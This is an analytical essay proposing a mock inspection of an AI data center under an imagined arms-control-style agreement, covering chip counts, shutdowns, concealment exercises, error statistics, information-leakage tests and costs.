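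The cost of a shutdown could also weaken verification. At $500,000 for 16 chips, the example site's chips cost about $770 million. If they had a useful life of five years, a two-year shutdown would waste about $300 million, before counting lost sales. A shutdown of that length may be realistic. The commentary on Article V cites an estimate of two to five years for on-chip monitoring that could withstand a state cheating in secret, although it gives a hopeful estimate of only one or two years for retrofitting tracked chips. During that time, the host would press for exemptions, and each exempted hall would need the more intrusive checks that the shutdown was meant to avoid.

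*Additional research for Plan A* reports another objection, from Tom Davidson, who calls the restricted chips "dry tinder". If the agreement collapsed, states could quickly use them for the research it had held back. He has a point, since START's successor was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and a sealed hall could be running again within a day. Destroying the chips would remove this risk, but it would also make hidden chips more valuable. While both sides keep sealed halls, each can restart its own if it catches the other cheating. Once those chips are destroyed, a state that secretly kept 30,000 might have more than anyone else.

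## What a rehearsal at an AI data center would test

A brief search covering the period up to December 2026 found no mock inspection of an AI data center by a government, institute or company. Someone may have held one privately, but the public record seems to contain only proposals.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) calls for trial audits and inspections of data centers as the last of five phases in building an international AI agency. Inspectors would visit only the largest clusters, and might just check randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with remote monitoring. Belfield considers this a long-term goal, since the IAEA agreed on its model inspection terms more than a decade after its founding. He adds that in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons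 Convention because it feared losing trade secrets.

The lobbying seems like a good reason to hold trials early, while operators can still influence the rules. Governments rehearsed chemical weapons inspections before they signed the treaty, and Britain and Norway rehearsed inspections without a treaty.

In August 2026 IFP, an American think tank, proposed a competition that would be closer to a rehearsal. Teams from government institutes, AI companies and elsewhere would each get a small cluster, make mock agreements about its use, and run real AI work on it. Prizes would go to teams that broke an agreement without the others catching them, and to teams that proved another had broken one. Each cluster would draw less than about a megawatt, enough for about 100 servers at 10 kW each.

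These contests would be a good test of instruments against people trying to defeat them. They would be a weaker test of escorting foreign visitors past servers that real customers are using. IFP also mentions no prize for correctly concluding that another team kept its word, so a contest like this might not measure false accusations.

IFP thinks a reliable international agreement reached today would probably need large-scale inspections or data center shutdowns, because the verification technology is immature. David (in Somerville) reaches a similar view in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), though he says he is not an expert and used AI heavily for his research. If they are right, the counting, cable checks and shutdown are the most important things to rehearse for now, and organizers can add the workload instruments as the technology improves.

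### Ten days at the example site

The following rehearsal is an illustration, as invented as the site where it takes place. Two imaginary states have an agreement with four rules:

- The site has no more chips than the host declared.
- No more than 16,384 chips, the number in two halls, can work together over fast links.
- Hall three only serves models.
- One block of 32 racks in hall two stays off after the host shuts it down.

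For each rule, the inspectors must answer "confirmed", "broken" or "could not tell". Their mandate also lists what they must not try to find out, such as the names of customers.

| Group | People | What they know |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 12 | The declaration and the access agreement |
| Host's negotiator, technicians and escorts | 16 | What they must protect |
| Host concealment team | 3 | The violation, if there is one |
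| Controllers | 6 | The whole script |
| Evaluators | 5 | The script, but only after the inspectors hand in their findings |
| Dispute panel | 3 | What the two sides tell it |
| Leakage specialists, off site | 6 | Only the material the evaluators give them |

That makes 51 people. IFP says that, "by some optimistic measures", barely 50 people in the world work on AI verification, so the organizers could not fill every place from that field, nor would they need to. Escorts should come from the operator's own staff, and former chemical or nuclear inspectors know more about negotiating access than most AI researchers do. The inspection team needs perhaps four people who know AI hardware well.

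Who should play the inspectors depends on the type of visit. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) found that institutional bodies conduct nine of the 13 challenge verifications in their treaty data, but only 21% of all the mechanisms. They infer that institutional credibility matters when relations are adversarial. They may be right, but the sample is small, and challenge inspections are concentrated in multilateral treaties, which are more likely to have an institution available. The rehearsal can try two arrangements, with a rival state's team for the routine visit and three inspectors from neutral countries for a short-notice visit on day nine.

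The two sides sign the access agreement a month beforehand. It sets the route, the covers, the number of servers to examine, and how quickly the host must answer a request. It lists the rooms the host wants to keep closed. It also defines ordinary words like "visit" and "building", since the inspectors in the 2010 warhead exercise lost much of a day to a disagreement over what "facility" meant.

Inspectors may bring the simple tools already described and any medical devices and hearing aids the host has cleared in advance. They write in numbered notebooks. They may take away the signed count, the list of discrepancies and refusals, the pass-or-fail results, and notes that the host has read. Photographs, serial numbers and detailed meter readings stay at the site under joint seal.

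| Day | What the inspectors do | What the evaluators look for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attend the briefing, check equipment, start the meters | Whether the declaration is clear enough to use |
| 2 | Count the boxes and trace power and cooling | Whether any covers prevent counting |
| 3–4 | Examine 59 randomly chosen servers | Wrong identifications; interruptions to live work |
| 5 | Check cables between halls | Whether inspectors see more of the network than agreed |
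| 6 | Compare the scheduler log with servers and meters | How many log fields the host has to open |
| 7 | Check hall three's workload, using openly run training elsewhere as a control | Alarms during permitted work |
| 8 | Watch the host shut down the block, then seal it | Whether power falls as expected |
| 9 | Visit one closed room at two hours' notice; discuss disputes | What access the host offers instead of full entry |
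| 10 | Check the seals and hand in findings | Whether the evidence supports the findings |

A mistake at a live site could cut off customers or expose a real secret, so anyone taking part can stop the exercise by saying an agreed phrase reserved for this purpose. Everyone then stands still, the inspectors close their notebooks, and the exercise clock stops. A duty officer from the operator's normal staff, who is on neither team, decides whether the danger is real.

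If a live service is failing, the controllers clear the hall until it recovers. If an inspector has seen a real secret, the duty officer removes the relevant page and records who saw it, while the evaluators note only that an exposure occurred. A second incident of either kind ends the exercise. The host's players might call a stop just to gain time, so the evaluators count the calls, and the controllers restore any time the inspectors lose.

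### Hiding something for the inspectors to find

The easiest way to create a violation at a working site is to change the declaration instead of the machines. If the site has 3,072 servers and the controllers give the inspectors a declaration of 2,918, the real count exceeds the declared one by about 5%, and no customer notices anything. The escorts do not see the declaration, so they can't give the violation away by looking nervous.

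One ten-day visit cannot show how often inspectors are right, so after the visit the organizers use the 64 servers in the shut-down block for 20 half-day sessions. Four groups of three inspectors do five sessions each, so that one unusually good group does not decide the result.

In ten sessions the host is guilty. The controllers choose two violations of each kind and tell only the host concealment team, which keeps up the deception during the visit:

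| Kind | What is wrong | What counts as finding it |
|---|---|---|
| Count | The number of servers or chips differs from the declaration | Reporting the difference and its rough size |
| Configuration | More chips can work together than the host declared | Identifying the undeclared connection |
| Workload | The servers do a different type of work | Naming the period and the servers involved |
| Records | The log or equipment register is false | Identifying an entry that other evidence contradicts |
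| Movement | A server has arrived, left or changed places without notice | Identifying the server or its empty place |

In the other ten sessions, the host is innocent. Five of these contain an ordinary fault, such as a dead server missing from the repair list, and five contain nothing unusual. The concealment team is present in every session and is sometimes unhelpful even when it has nothing to hide. The inspectors know that the host is innocent in some sessions, but not in how many.

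The evaluators count missed violations, false accusations and "could not tell" answers separately. If they counted only errors, a group could get a perfect record by never reaching a conclusion. They also ask each group for the probability that the host broke the rules, and score it by the squared error (the Brier score), so lower is better. A group that answers 80% gets 0.04 if the host broke the rules, because (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and 0.64 if it didn't. Always answering 50% gets 0.25, so a group with a higher average would have done better by answering 50% every time.

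The organizers should publish the success rate for each kind of violation but keep secret how the concealment team worked, because those details would help a real cheater. IFP wants intelligence agencies and other highly skilled attackers to look for ways around the methods used in a pilot data center. They would make a much better concealment team than volunteers, and they would probably insist on secrecy anyway.

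### How little a perfect score proves

Suppose the inspectors catch all ten violations. If their true miss rate is *m*, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − *m*)¹⁰. At a miss rate of 26%, that chance is still about 5%, so the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 26%.

| Trials with a violation, none missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 10% |
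| 59 | 5% |

The top row matters because the sessions include only two violations of each kind. Inspectors could catch both movement violations and still miss more than three-quarters of such violations in the long run. If they missed one of the ten violations overall, the upper bound on their miss rate would rise to 39%. Similarly, ten sessions with an innocent host and no false accusation would be compatible with a false-accusation rate of up to 26%.

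Running 59 guilty sessions would take months, but the organizers can test the slowest part of the inspection more quickly. The sampling formula already gives the chance of choosing a bad server, so they only need to test whether inspectors recognize one once they have chosen it. A pair of inspectors could do 59 of these recognition trials in about 20 hours.

Ten trials would again leave a lot of doubt. Even if inspectors recognized all ten bad servers, the true recognition rate could be as low as 74%. At that rate, inspectors who checked 59 servers at a site where 5% are bad would have about an 89% chance of recognizing at least one bad server, rather than 95%.

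Testing the parts separately also helps because successful sampling in the small block would be weak evidence that sampling would work at the whole site. If three of the block's 64 servers were bad, the inspectors would need to examine 40 for a 95% chance of including at least one. Those 40 are nearly two-thirds of the block, whereas 59 servers are about 2% of the whole site.

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble what a real host would do. Ten trials with the same kind of replica mainly show whether inspectors can recognize that replica. A state could spend years preparing a deception, while the concealment team has a few weeks. But real inspectors could return several times and use intelligence from elsewhere. It is hard to say which difference matters more, so treaty negotiators should not use the miss rate from a rehearsal, without adjustment, as an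 estimate of the real one.

### Telling a fault from a violation

False accusations may be as damaging to an agreement as missed violations. Suppose inspectors catch 90% of guilty hosts and wrongly accuse 10% of innocent ones. If one host in 20 is guilty, 200 inspections would produce nine correct accusations and 19 false ones, so about two accusations in three would be wrong.

Innocent discrepancies are probably common. DCNN's *Fluke warns AI boom exposes 'confidence crisis'* reports on a survey of more than 150 data center professionals in London in 2026. Only 22% fully trusted their test and measurement data to reflect real operating conditions, and 19% fully trusted it during peak load or failures. Half had unplanned outages or major performance disruptions at least once a year. Fluke sells test equipment and benefits from worry about bad measurements, which is a reason for some caution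 about the exact figures. Even so, inspectors who treated every odd reading as evidence of cheating would soon accuse an honest operator.

The rehearsal therefore needs a fixed procedure for discrepancies:

1. The inspectors report the discrepancy immediately, and both sides seal the equipment and records involved.
2. The host has 24 hours to explain. Records that it committed to before the discrepancy came up count for more than documents it produces afterward.
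3. Both sides repeat the measurement together with a different instrument.
4. If the discrepancy remains, the inspectors examine a larger sample to see whether it is isolated.
5. After 72 hours, the dispute panel writes down both explanations and the evidence for each. It can recommend more access, but it cannot order the host to open anything.

The larger sample can show whether the mistakes all help the host. Careless staff will sometimes list a server that has been removed and sometimes forget one that has arrived. If errors in either direction were equally likely, the chance that eight mistakes would all understate the number of servers would be 1 in 256. Eight such mistakes alone would not prove cheating, because a busy site might be slow to register new equipment. In that case, the unlisted servers should be recent arrivals with delivery records.

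Repairs are another test. An honest operator normally wants a broken meter or camera fixed quickly, and its repair log should show when staff noticed the fault. Inspectors should become more suspicious if the same instrument fails whenever they ask about the same racks.

Some disputes will remain open after all five steps. The evaluators can then compare the panel's conclusion with the script, which is impossible after a real inspection. They should record how often the procedure cleared an innocent host and how long it took. They should also record how much extra information the host had to reveal, because a host that could prove its innocence only by opening its customer records would have lost the confidentiality that managed access is meant to protect.

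### Testing what the inspectors took away

The host's players may wrongly believe that they protected everything. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* argues that each additional measure of assurance may expose valuable information, and that better AI analysis makes it easier both to detect violations and to infer unrelated secrets. The organizers can test the host's protections by asking independent specialists to try to reconstruct what the host was hiding.

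Before the visit, the controllers invent 20 facts and put them where real secrets would be, such as a customer's name under a cover, a project in the log, or plans to expand hall two. The facts are invented because a specialist who uncovered a real secret would then know it. Each invented fact becomes a question with four possible answers.

The six specialists work in two groups of three. One group gets the declaration, satellite images and other public material. The other gets the same material plus everything the inspectors took away. It also gets an hour with each inspector, because the host could not check what the inspectors remembered when they left. Both groups may use the best AI tools available.

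A group that guessed would get about five of the 20 answers right. Suppose the group without the inspectors' material gets six right and the group with it gets 11. The visit may have revealed about five facts, but with only 20 questions the gap could be due to luck. If both groups get 11, the visit probably added little, and the host should review its declaration and public records.

Invented facts work less well for technical secrets that the machines themselves produce, such as the efficiency of a training run. The specialists can instead submit estimates of these, and the operator's engineers can judge the estimates without telling the specialists how close they came.

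A test based on a single visit will also underestimate how much information regular inspections would leak. The evaluators could give the specialists material from several visits, then store it securely and repeat the test when better AI tools appear. The specialists may be unable to identify a project now but succeed with the same notes in two years.

IFP describes a possible way to avoid the problem of human memory. A trusted AI system would inspect the sensitive information, give a minimal answer such as "the agreement was not breached", and then have its memory wiped. IFP says the technology is not mature. In a rehearsal, the AI system could examine the records in the evidence room after the human inspectors had finished, and the evaluators could compare both sets of findings with the script.

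The organizers could also run some sessions with serial numbers covered and others with them visible, then compare the violations found and the facts leaked. If inspectors found no more violations with the numbers visible, the host could reasonably keep them covered. If they found more violations but more facts leaked, the two governments would have to decide whether the extra detections were worth the extra leaks. That would be a political judgment, which is how War on the Rocks describes the numbers of inspections proposed in 1963.

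### What it would cost

The operator's costs depend mainly on how many chips are out of service and for how long. If a chip-hour is worth $2, keeping the 512 chips in the block free for 20 days costs about $490,000 (245,760 chip-hours). Taking each of the 59 sampled servers out of service for four hours adds only about $4,000. Closing a whole hall for the ten-day visit would cost about $3.9 million, which is a strong reason to keep the rest of the site in service.

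Large training runs complicate this estimate, because removing one server can stop every chip in the run. Stopping a run on 15,000 chips for ten minutes would waste about $5,000. About 36 of the 59 sampled servers would probably belong to such a run, so removing them one at a time, with a ten-minute stop for each, would waste about $180,000. The two sides should therefore draw the whole sample first, seal the racks, and replace all the chosen servers with idle ones during a single pause.

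Staff would cost more than lost computing time. At $1,500 per person per day, 51 people for 20 working days come to about $1.5 million. Adding the reserved block and the sampled servers brings the total to about $2 million, before travel, legal work and preparation. Preparation could easily cost more than everything else, given that the nuclear test exercise in Jordan took four years to organize. The operator would also have to check whether its customers' contracts allow foreign visitors near their servers.

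Buying the equipment would cost far more than borrowing it. IFP says a single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and an ideal cluster for developing verification tools might cost tens of millions. At $250,000 each, the block's 64 servers would cost $16 million. IFP suggests that AI companies and cloud providers lend or donate hardware for shared testbeds, which could also host the half-day sessions.

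A new data center would be a good place for the full visit if the organizers could use it shortly before it opened. The power, cooling and chips would be real, but there would be no customers to disturb and fewer secrets to expose. IFP wants the US government to prototype a highly secure data center and cites a RAND estimate of $37–50 million for a proof of concept. Inspectors could rehearse there before the operator loaded any sensitive models.

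Teams could practice some of the work with records even earlier. NVIDIA's *How to Validate an AI Factory Software Stack Ahead of Hardware Delivery* (2026) describes tools for testing a data center's GPU software without GPUs. NVIDIA offers them to customers whose hardware has not arrived, but controllers might be able to use a similar simulation to produce job records with known errors and have many inspectors look for them. Teams would still need a real hall to test whether a cover hides the gap between two servers, or whether tired escorts let an inspector wander off.
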